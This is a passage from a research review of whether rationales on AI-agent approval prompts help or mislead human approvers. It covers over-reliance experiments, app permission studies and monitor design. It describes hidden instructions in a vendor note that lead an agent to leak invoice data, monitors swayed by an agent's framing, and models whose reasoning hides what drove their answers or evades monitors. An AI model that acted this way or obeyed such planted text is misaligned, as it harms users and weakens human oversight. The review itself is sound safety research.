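Some prompts might give the approver a summary without the raw material. An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) shows the danger of this. They gave 162 people a table of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation, and asked them to mark each entry correct or incorrect. About 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only a language model's explanation of the entry.

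People given explanations took 25 seconds per decision and were 81% accurate overall, compared with 33 seconds and 83% for those given the paragraphs, and 46 seconds and 86% for those given the article. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Someone who looked only at speed and accuracy might well have chosen the explanations.

People accepted 86.5% of the entries when they had explanations, 64.7% when they had paragraphs and 71.5% when they had the article. Together with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that people caught only about 40% of the wrong entries with an explanation, compared with about 81% with the paragraphs and 74% with the article. Signal detection measures calculated from the averages show similar sensitivity (d′) in all three groups, between 1.8 and 2.0, but a much higher threshold for rejecting an entry (c) with explanations, at about 1.2,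 than with the article (0.3) or the paragraphs (0.1). The explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept any entry, with little effect on their ability to tell right entries from wrong ones.

This was a severe test of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify every entry, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one. Participants who saw explanations also had no article to check the entries against. An approver who can read the raw command is better placed to catch mistakes, if they read it. Explanations did harm mainly on entries that summarised several points. On simple facts, such as a study's location, the three groups were about equally accurate. A rationale may therefore be most dangerous when someone is asked to approve a long script, because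 a summary saves the most effort there.

### Why reasons might increase agreement

Anchoring is the simplest explanation for these results, and it may account for the influence of a verdict, but it doesn't explain the additional influence of the reasons. If anchoring were the whole explanation, a bare verdict would do about as much harm as a verdict with reasons. Instead, the estimated harm was much greater when the verdict came with a rationale. Hiding the verdict would also remove the problem, and the evidence supports this prediction reasonably well. In the DeepMind study, people who saw evidence and reasoning without the verdict were not significantly worse than unaided people on the assistant's mistakes. Xu and colleagues also noticed that on some questions people seemed to settle on the first candidate and overlook a correct second one.

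Another possibility is that people mistake fluent writing for competence. If so, they should agree more often with better-written rationales, whether or not the arguments are sound. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to side with the AI when its narrative was more persuasive and more consistent across the judging criteria. This is suggestive, but the more persuasive narratives may also have contained better arguments. Separating the effect of style from that of argument would require rationales with the same content written in different styles.

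*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this. People predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could reconsider. Some saw no explanation, while the rest saw which facts had influenced the AI, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or a written text. When the AI disagreed with them, the text multiplied the odds that people would switch to its answer by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, and the bar chart multiplied them by 4.9. Both estimates have very wide margins of error and apply to people with no previous experience of AI. Still, the bar chart raised the odds without any prose, so fluent writing can't be the only cause.

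The results on trust also fit poorly with the fluency account. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who were given the explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the paragraphs or the article. But their trust in the AI that had filled in the table rose. They may have concluded that it was reliable because they had found so few mistakes.

Another possible explanation is that people who have read a verdict look for support and pass over whatever contradicts it. This is a guess, because none of these experiments recorded which pieces of evidence people read after seeing a verdict. If it is right, evidence would do harm only when a verdict accompanied it. The DeepMind results seem to fit, but every group that saw both the evidence and the verdict also saw the AI's reasoning, so the reasoning may have caused the harm. A group shown only the evidence and the verdict would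 have helped to settle this. The mouse data from MIT Solve point the other way, because evaluators who looked harder at some of the AI's reasons overruled it more often. But people who already doubted the AI may simply have clicked more.

Finally, people may not read the reasons. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well, and some people may have read it and preferred to give the right answer. But people also spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases, which suggests they read it lightly.

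People may even have a motive to avoid reading a monitor's reasons. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which participants whose bonuses depended on repayment wanted the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination. Someone in a hurry to finish a task might likewise avoid reading a monitor's objections.

If nobody read the reasons, any effect would come from the mere presence of an explanation. That is hard to rule out. In the DeepMind study, people spent longer on each sentence with every kind of assistance, so they were doing something with it, but the extra time does not prove that they read carefully. Laziness alone does not seem to explain over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had found that higher rewards reduce over-reliance by making it worthwhile to check. But when Jain and colleagues offered to double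 people's hourly pay for high accuracy, unaided people did better on the sentences the assistant got wrong, while those who saw its rationale and verdict still relied on it too much.

The dropout experiment suggests that people may ignore a rationale under some conditions and be persuaded by it under others. People spent only about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with their first answer, as it did for everyone who encountered the hidden instruction. When the AI disagreed, they took longer and were more likely to switch to its answer if they had a text or a chart. Among people without experience of AI, 77% of those given a text switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Among those with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. Developers who use coding agents are probably more like the second group.

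This pattern would be a problem for approval prompts. An approver who already plans to allow a harmful action, and sees that the monitor would allow it too, has little reason to read on and find the detail that reveals the danger.

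## When a rationale can be checked

People who agreed with wrong verdicts in the DeepMind and MIT Solve experiments may have been saving effort, since checking a claim takes time and may settle nothing, and agreeing is usually right. If so, a monitor could reduce over-reliance by giving reasons that an approver can check quickly. This is the strongest argument for putting reasons on approval prompts, and it has some experimental support.

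### Weighing effort against error

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. Someone who gets an answer from an AI can spend effort doing the task alone or checking the answer, or can accept it and risk a mistake. On this account, an explanation makes people more careful only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, it didn't. For example, following an AI's written argument about a reading passage took about as much work as reading the passage.

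The researchers tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no detectable difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In the largest mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The researchers had also predicted a benefit in the medium mazes, so the results only partly supported their account.

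In a second experiment, which is more instructive for approval prompts, another 170 people got the AI's route in words, as a list of steps such as "left, up, right, up". The list contained everything they needed to check the answer, yet they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. It seems a rationale can include enough facts to expose a mistake and still be useless if the facts take too much work to apply. A monitor might accurately report that a deletion pattern "matches all unprotected branches older than 90 days", but the approver would still have to work out which eleven branches those were unless the monitor listed them.

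The researchers then made the AI's mistakes even more obvious by changing the colour of the route after it hit a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it, and each was shown about three wrong answers. Two further experiments fit the account. In one, mentioned earlier, people over-relied on the AI less when the reward for each correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent. In the other, people gave up more of their pay for a highlighted route than for written directions.

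The mazes were a very favourable test because every mistake showed up as a line through a wall, but a monitor's false report that all eleven branches are merged would look just like a true one. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, a 2023 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few kinds of explanation that people can check with much less work than doing the task by hand.

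The study also counted every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance, even though someone guessing at random would pick the AI's wrong exit 25% of the time. It shows that a highlighted route can be safer than an answer alone, but it did not compare either with how people did on the same mazes without help.

### What makes a reason checkable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. Many explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, for instance by listing the details of a defendant's history that most influenced a prediction of reoffending. Such a list could describe the model's workings perfectly and still give a judge no way to tell whether the prediction is right.

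Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to solutions of NP-complete problems in computer science, which are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it may take an enormous search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. A route through a maze can also be hard to find, but it is easy to check once it is highlighted.

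They also sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were known, and some of those decisions could have gone the other way. For example, they classed written rationales for questions about long texts as uncheckable in one study but checkable in another, where the rationales were interactive. The DeepMind study also fits poorly with a simple version of their theory. Quoted evidence helped people when it was shown alone, but it did not protect them from the AI's mistakes when the AI's reasoning and verdict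 were added.

Fok and Weld mention a limit to the maze comparison. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid one doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, one fact can justify denying an agent's action, but no single fact can establish that nothing is wrong with it. If a monitor says "Deny, because this branch contains a colleague's unmerged work", an approver who confirms this has a good reason to deny the action. If the monitor says "Allow", the approver might confirm that every branch is merged and still not realise that a colleague's release script uses one of them. Checkable reasons should therefore be most useful for testing a monitor's objections. They offer less protection when the monitor wrongly clears an action, which is the mistake that leads to unsafe approvals.

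Microsoft's design guidance *Verification-focused explanations* nevertheless recommends giving users evidence that helps them check an AI's output. It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with real users.

### Linking an action to its consequences

Hossain and colleagues ran the closest test on agent actions. They designed an approval prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for actions that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, so an approver can spot the problem only by connecting the file to the rows it came from.

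Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions, making 960 decisions in total. Twenty people were assigned to each of four interfaces. The basic prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and included their combined consequence. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not show whether this broke the user's rule.

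| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions denied | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

The values of d′ and c come from the pooled counts, using the formulas given earlier. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The ledger's links and statement of consequences were associated with a further drop of 8.3 percentage points, or 7.9 after adjustment. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. This interval includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that the ledger was better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. People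 using the ledger decided about five seconds faster than people using the log, but took twice as long as people using the basic prompt.

The gain in sensitivity is also uncertain. A rough calculation that treats all the decisions as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 1.1 for the rise in d′ from the basic prompt to the ledger. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made 12 decisions. The fall in c is much clearer, with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.8. The greater willingness to deny actions is therefore better established than the improvement in judgement. In ordinary use, the extra denials would mostly block legitimate work, because malicious actions are much rarer than in the study, where they made up half of the actions.

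The ledger's results were weakest when a violation depended on a connection across several steps, which is one of the cases where it should have helped most. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe actions with the ledger and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for a long chain of events, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

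Every statement of consequences in the experiment was true, and none came with a verdict. The experiment therefore didn't test whether approvers would notice a false statement, or whether they would keep checking if the prompt also included a verdict to allow the action. Hossain and colleagues recognise that a confident but false summary could cause automation bias, and they call for an experiment with deliberately false summaries.

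Such mistakes would occur in practice. In a separate test without human participants, the monitor behind the ledger flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It flagged 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when records were complete, but only 51 when some of the agent's activity went unrecorded. An approver might then see a history that looks complete but lacks the crucial step.

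In the same test, people denied only 76% of unsafe actions and wrongly denied 14% of safe ones, even with a perfectly accurate ledger. The monitor, tested separately on different cases, flagged 89% of violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 safe actions (4%). The comparison is rough because the cases differed, but it gives no sign that the approvers improved on the monitor alone.

### Traces that look reasonable

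Easier checking can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using a web-browsing agent in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system. The participants mostly judged the results of whole tasks rather than approving single actions, but they had a similar kind of evidence, a record of what the agent planned, did and saw, known as a trace.

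The first study used the system's ordinary trace, which many participants found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

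In the second study, participants reviewed finished tasks with three shorter displays, all linked to annotated screenshots: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with clickable citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. This ranking is tentative, because each display came with different tasks and each percentage rests on about 23 judgements.

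When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Some pointed to the supporting evidence on the screen. One remarked that all the information they would have relied on was there, and then approved a wrong answer. The displays also repeated some of the agent's mistakes. If the trace falsely indicated that the agent had met a requirement, the researchers ticked it on the checklist. The study therefore partly tested false summaries, and people missed about a third of the wrong answers even with the best display.

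For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it than with the old interface, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The result is compatible with people weighing effort against error. If checking becomes easier, they may finish sooner instead of checking more thoroughly.

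In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with each richer interface. The kind of error may explain the difference. In the invoice example, the log contained the decisive fact, and the approver only had to connect it to the proposed action. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed. A trace shows what an agent did, so it is much less helpful for finding what the agent failed to consider. One participant in the second study complained that citations let people check an answer only along the path the agent had taken. Listing the agent's assumptions partly addresses this problem, and participants praised the checklist for doing so.

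### Reasons for changing a convoy's route

A US Army experiment had more favorable results for reasons given in words. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people, recruited through a university, guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while watching for threats and answering questions from their commander. At 18 points, a software agent suggested a change of route, which the operator could accept or reject. Six of the suggestions were wrong. Attentive operators could identify these because messages from the commander indicated whether a hazard on the original route was real.

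One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the agent's reason for it, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the underlying information was.

| What operators saw | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Correct suggestions rejected, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 |

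When given a reason, people accepted almost two thirds fewer wrong suggestions, and the small rise in wrongful rejections was not statistically significant. The averages imply that d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.2 and c fell from about 0.8 to 0.2, so people became better at judging suggestions and readier to reject them. Unlike the fact-checking and screening studies, this experiment found that recommendations with a reason worked clearly better than bare ones. A likely explanation is that operators could compare the reason with what their commander had told them. An approver is in a similar position when a monitor's objection concerns something they already know, such as which branches they meant to delete.

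Adding a true and relevant detail can apparently make a useful rationale worse. The third group was also told the age of the information, which was relevant because an old report of a hazard is less reliable than a new one. This removed most of the rationale's benefit, and the group's implied d′ was about 1.7. The cause is unclear. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra detail created ambiguity, which led people to defer to the agent. They also mention overload, but the third group did not report a significantly higher workload than the second.

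Operators' opinions would have been a poor guide for choosing a display. Those who saw only the reason performed best, but they rated the agent less usable than the other two groups did.

In a second experiment, where operators could also see possible hazards on the proposed route, the agent's reasons had little effect on how often people accepted its wrong suggestions. Perhaps people need an explanation less when they can already see the relevant facts. If so, a rationale would add most to an approval prompt that shows little else, and much less to one that shows the exact command and the user's original instructions.

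The agent's reasons differed from a monitor's rationale in some important ways. The agent was explaining its own proposal, and it used short, standard messages about a few types of event. A language model can produce a much more persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion. The study also had only 20 people in each group.

### Whether people open the evidence

If looking at evidence protects people from bad advice, a rationale could do harm by persuading them not to look. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 208 online participants an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and asked whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's confidence score and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group got no further explanation, another read an argument for the verdict, and a third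 read an explanation of why the AI was confident or uncertain.

Explanations reduced how much of the evidence people opened without measurably changing their decisions. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who read an argument for the verdict and 55% of those who read about the AI's uncertainty. The three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates (36%, 39% and 32%), and these differences could easily be due to chance. They also accepted correct verdicts about equally often.

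Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to evidence. That may be true, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. No group judged the claims without the AI either, so all three might have relied on it too much, and to the same degree. That would reconcile the result with the harm DeepMind found when it compared aided people with unaided ones.

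The study does suggest that people will read evidence if it is nearby. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where an AI gave links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. By that logic, approvers are more likely to read a command on the prompt itself than one in a separate list, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But these participants had up to five minutes for each of eight claims, while people using the basic prompt in the ledger experiment typically spent 16 seconds on an action.

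People who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. The correlations were weak, but they suggest that approvers who are more likely to accept a monitor's mistakes may also be less likely to open the evidence that would reveal them.

The monitor also has to find the right evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on this task for coding agents. In one part, the models read records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user gave feedback on the agent's work. They had to identify any important decision that the user should verify and point to the evidence for it. Grouping the record into linked activities beforehand improved most of the scores, but even so, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. An approval prompt that relied on any of these models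 would therefore often direct the approver to the wrong part of the record. The eight included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and newer models may do better.

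## Where the stated reason comes from

The words "all eleven branches are merged and belong to you" could reach an approver in three ways. The agent may have written them to support its own request. A monitor may have written them after checking the branches. Or a monitor may have repeated the agent's statement in its own rationale, so that the approver sees two endorsements of one unchecked claim. The sentence looks the same each time, but it is much better evidence if it comes from a monitor that checked the branches.

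Most research on reasons given by the requester is about phone app permissions. When an app requests access to a phone's location or camera, the operating system asks the user to allow or deny it, and the app's developer can add a reason. Like an agent that can't finish its task without approval, the developer has an interest in the user's answer.

### Reasons from the party that wants approval

Joshua Tan and colleagues (2014) studied purpose strings, the reasons developers can add to iPhone permission requests. In an online survey of 772 smartphone users, people were more likely to grant requests that included a reason. According to Berke and Johnson's (2026) summary in *Approximate vs Precise*, this happened regardless of the reason's content.

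The effect seemed large on people's own phones too. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded the permission decisions of 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Users denied 15.4% of requests without an explanation and 7.1% of requests with one. Explanations were still associated with fewer denials in a statistical model that accounted for the user, the app, the permission type and whether the user had expected the request.

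But developers chose whether to explain, so the apps that did may have differed in ways the model did not account for. The count of denials is also incomplete. Some apps first show their own explanation with a "Not Now" button and make the formal request only if the user agrees. When a user pressed "Not Now", the researchers' software recorded no denial because the formal request never appeared. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals when they went through the English messages by hand, but left them out of the published rates.

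The omission could reverse the result. The study captured 1,804 explanations that came before a recorded decision, so the 7.1% denial rate represents about 130 denials. Adding the 540 refusals would raise the rate to roughly 28%, well above the rate for unexplained requests. The estimate is rough because one user may have dismissed the same message several times. Still, the study can't establish that explanations made people less likely to refuse.

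Experiments that assign reasons at random avoid both problems. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) had 473 people try four mock apps each. The apps asked for permission either at launch or when the user reached the relevant feature, and either with or without a reason. The reasons were informative, for example that a travel app needed the user's location to find nearby bus stops. Giving a reason multiplied the odds that users granted permission by 2.7, and waiting until they reached the feature multiplied the odds by about 1.5. The grant rate, estimated from a statistical model, was 74% for requests made at launch without a reason and 92% for requests made at the feature with a reason.

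People also felt better informed when they had a reason, by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale if the request came at launch but only about 0.3 points if in context. Presumably they had already inferred part of the reason from the context. Similarly, reasons had little effect in the second convoy experiment once operators could see the possible hazards themselves.

However, when the researchers asked participants to recall the reason, 49% of the answers were correct and 45% were unrelated to it. 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the reason, which would have made its source neutral. Approvers could also mistake who wrote what if a prompt shows the agent's description of an action next to the monitor's assessment without labeling the source of each.

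In *The Power of Words* (2025), Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel tested different wordings of permission requests on 960 people. Everyone saw a reason, but some reasons named the feature that needed the permission and others stated only that the app needed it "to work correctly". The specific reasons made people feel slightly better informed but did not detectably change how often they granted permission. An assurance that the app would not collect or transfer personal data raised the odds of a grant by 43%, even though nothing on the screen supported it. People also felt better informed when the reason mentioned a privacy policy, although it included no details of the policy and no link to it. An approver's feeling of being informed is therefore weak evidence that they learned anything useful from the rationale.

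Websites that explain their permission requests also get more approvals, but again the cause is unclear. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari et al., 2025) compared the explanations on web pages with Chrome's records of how users responded. Compared with pages that gave no reason, grant rates were 8 percentage points higher on pages that gave a reason in a neutral tone and 18 points higher on pages that gave one in a positive tone. But they were also about 15 points higher on pages that showed a banner or dialog only after a user had failed to grant permission. Such a message can at most influence a second attempt, so sites that explain their requests probably differ from other sites in other ways too.

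The largest randomised experiment found that stated reasons had no detectable effect on what people allowed. Berke and Johnson showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from three imaginary apps. A wallpaper app had no need for the user's location, a local news app needed only an approximate one, and a ride-hailing app worked better with a precise one. Some people saw no reason, while others saw an informative reason, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising. The type of app had a large effect. People refused the wallpaper app 42.9% of the time and the ride-hailing app 2.4% of the time.

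Only 32% of participants could identify the last reason they had seen. Berke and Johnson found no effect even among those who did, so inattention doesn't fully explain the result. Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, appear to describe the same experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate findings. They add that reasons that didn't mention advertising could improve people's opinion of Android, apparently without changing their decisions.

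It is hard to say why reasons raised grant rates in 2014 and 2021 but not in 2026. People may have learned to skip the text after years of permission prompts. The 2021 experiment also showed the reason in its own dialog before the request, where it was harder to miss. If these differences explain the results, the effect of an agent's stated reason will depend on where it appears and how many prompts the approver has already seen.

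### Persuasion or better information

If people grant more requests when given reasons, the reasons may have helped them judge which requests to grant (higher sensitivity) or only made them more willing to grant requests in general (a lower threshold). The phone studies can't properly separate these effects because they rarely establish which requests a well-informed user would have refused.

Berke and Johnson's experiment comes closest to testing whether people use stated reasons as information. Mentioning advertising did not detectably reduce the permissions people granted a wallpaper app, though it should have if they had used the reasons that way. Most people let the app have their location. They still made sensible distinctions between apps. Among those who allowed access, 91% gave the ride-hailing app their precise location, while 71% gave the news app only an approximate one. They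 seem to have judged requests by what they already knew about that kind of app.

The phone-monitoring study is consistent with this. Users denied 26.9% of the requests they had not expected when using the app, compared with 12.2% of the requests they had expected. An approver might similarly judge an agent's action by whether it fits the task. A stated reason could help the approver by showing how an odd-looking command serves the user's goal, but it could also mislead them by making an unnecessary command seem like part of the task.

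Developers' reasons are not always true either. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. Many of the 323 developers Smith and Jain surveyed supported a rule requiring apps to give reasons, but worried about dishonesty and about how the platform would verify the reasons.

### Reasons that say nothing

The idea that any reason will do goes back to a photocopier experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at a university library and asked to go first. Each request came with no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or a "placebic" one that added no information ("because I have to make copies"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer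 pages to copy than the other person, and large if more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but did not help for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people comply out of habit when a request has the usual form, but think about its content when complying takes effort.

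The well-known result for small favours rests on very few people. Fourteen of 15 agreed when they heard the placebic reason, and nine of 15 when they heard none. A two-sided exact test comparing these two groups gives p = 0.08. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), suggests that people pay more attention than the earlier result implies. In its first study, with 82 people at copying machines, people complied less often when the experimenter's reason was something within the experimenter's control.

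Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) ran a laboratory study in which 30 people used a nutrition recommender that gave no explanation, a placebic explanation or a real one. The placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference, and trust is only indirectly related to whether people accept bad advice.

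The phone studies give mixed support to the idea. Tan's results look like a placebo effect, since a reason helped regardless of its content. In Berke and Johnson's experiment, however, even the empty reason had no detectable effect. Placebic reasons may sometimes work, but designers of approval prompts can't assume that people will respond to them as they did at the copier.

If Langer and colleagues are right that people think more about requests that take more effort to grant, approvers may give a dangerous command the same kind of attention that people at the copier gave to a small favour. Letting a stranger copy 20 pages takes time, but approving a command takes one click, whether it lists a folder or deletes a colleague's work.

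### Keeping the agent's account from the monitor

A phone app shows every user the same reason, but an agent can write a new argument for each action. If a monitor reads that argument and accepts it, it may give the approver the agent's reason as its own. To prevent this, Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its monitor. Anthropic also removes the agent's descriptions of its commands and the output of its tools, so the monitor sees only the user's messages and the commands themselves.

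Tool output is risky because files and web pages can contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic argues that the monitor rarely needs to see it. For example, sending a user's passwords to an outside website conflicts with the user's wishes no matter what led the agent to try it.

Anthropic also tested a monitor that could read the agent's messages and the tool output. It did worse on the company's set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and leaves more room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. A monitor that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see the messages in which they had authorised them.

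These tests support the design, but they don't show how much the agent's prose misleads a monitor. The test set is small, and Anthropic does not report the size of the drop. The variant that did worse included both the agent's messages and the tool output, so either one, or the extra length, could have caused the drop.

Without the tool output, the monitor also lacks facts it may need. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, and the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. In the branch case, the monitor would see the deletion pattern but not the list of branches the agent had retrieved, so it couldn't tell the approver which branches matched or contained unmerged work.

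This conflicts with the previous section's case for checkable reasons. A monitor that reads less of what the agent has read and written judges more independently but can offer fewer specific facts. The monitor could look up the branches itself with read-only commands. That would take time and again expose it to text an attacker might have planted, but its statement about the branches would no longer depend on the agent's account.

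Some of an agent's framing can still reach the monitor when the agent's messages are hidden. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent, and write its instructions. The monitor sees those instructions where the user's messages would normally be, so everything they ask for looks authorised. To address this, Anthropic also reviews the handover, when the monitor can still compare the new task with what the real user wrote.

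The monitor can also misread the user on its own. Anthropic describes a user who said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to code). The monitor took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the work.

Finally, a monitor that doesn't read the agent's reasoning can't detect bad intentions that the reasoning reveals behind harmless-looking actions. Anthropic therefore regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. If an agent keeps its intentions out of its reasoning, its actions can still reveal them.

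### Whether a rationale reports the cause of the verdict

Even an independent monitor may give a reason that had little to do with its verdict. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. Claude Code's monitor allows most actions at a quick first pass that involves no reasoning, so any reason for allowing them would have to come afterwards. But when the monitor goes on to a second review, its reasoning could have influenced the verdict.

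A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that write out their reasoning. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length and detail did not indicate faithfulness.

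In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. By the researchers' measure, this happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Stronger models were much more consistent, though consistency is an easier test than admitting a hint's influence.

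Written reasoning is probably more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that helps produce it. When they made tasks hard enough to require intermediate steps, the models had to reveal more of those steps. A monitor may need written reasoning to work out what a long script will do, but it can recognise an ordinary deletion command at once and justify its verdict later.

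These experiments tested models that are now old, mostly on questions very different from reviewing an agent's action. They also examined the models' full reasoning, whereas an approval prompt has room for only a sentence or two, so a monitor that reasoned faithfully could still leave the decisive point out of its summary.

An unfaithful reason can still be a good one. If the monitor objects that a branch contains a colleague's unmerged work, and it does, the approver should deny the deletion whatever caused the objection. Faithfulness matters more when the approver is looking for the monitor's mistakes. Suppose the monitor cleared the deletion because it misread an earlier message as consent, but its rationale mentions only that the branches are merged. An approver who checks only that rationale will confirm that the branches are merged and won't discover the misread message.

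### What an approver can infer from a good argument

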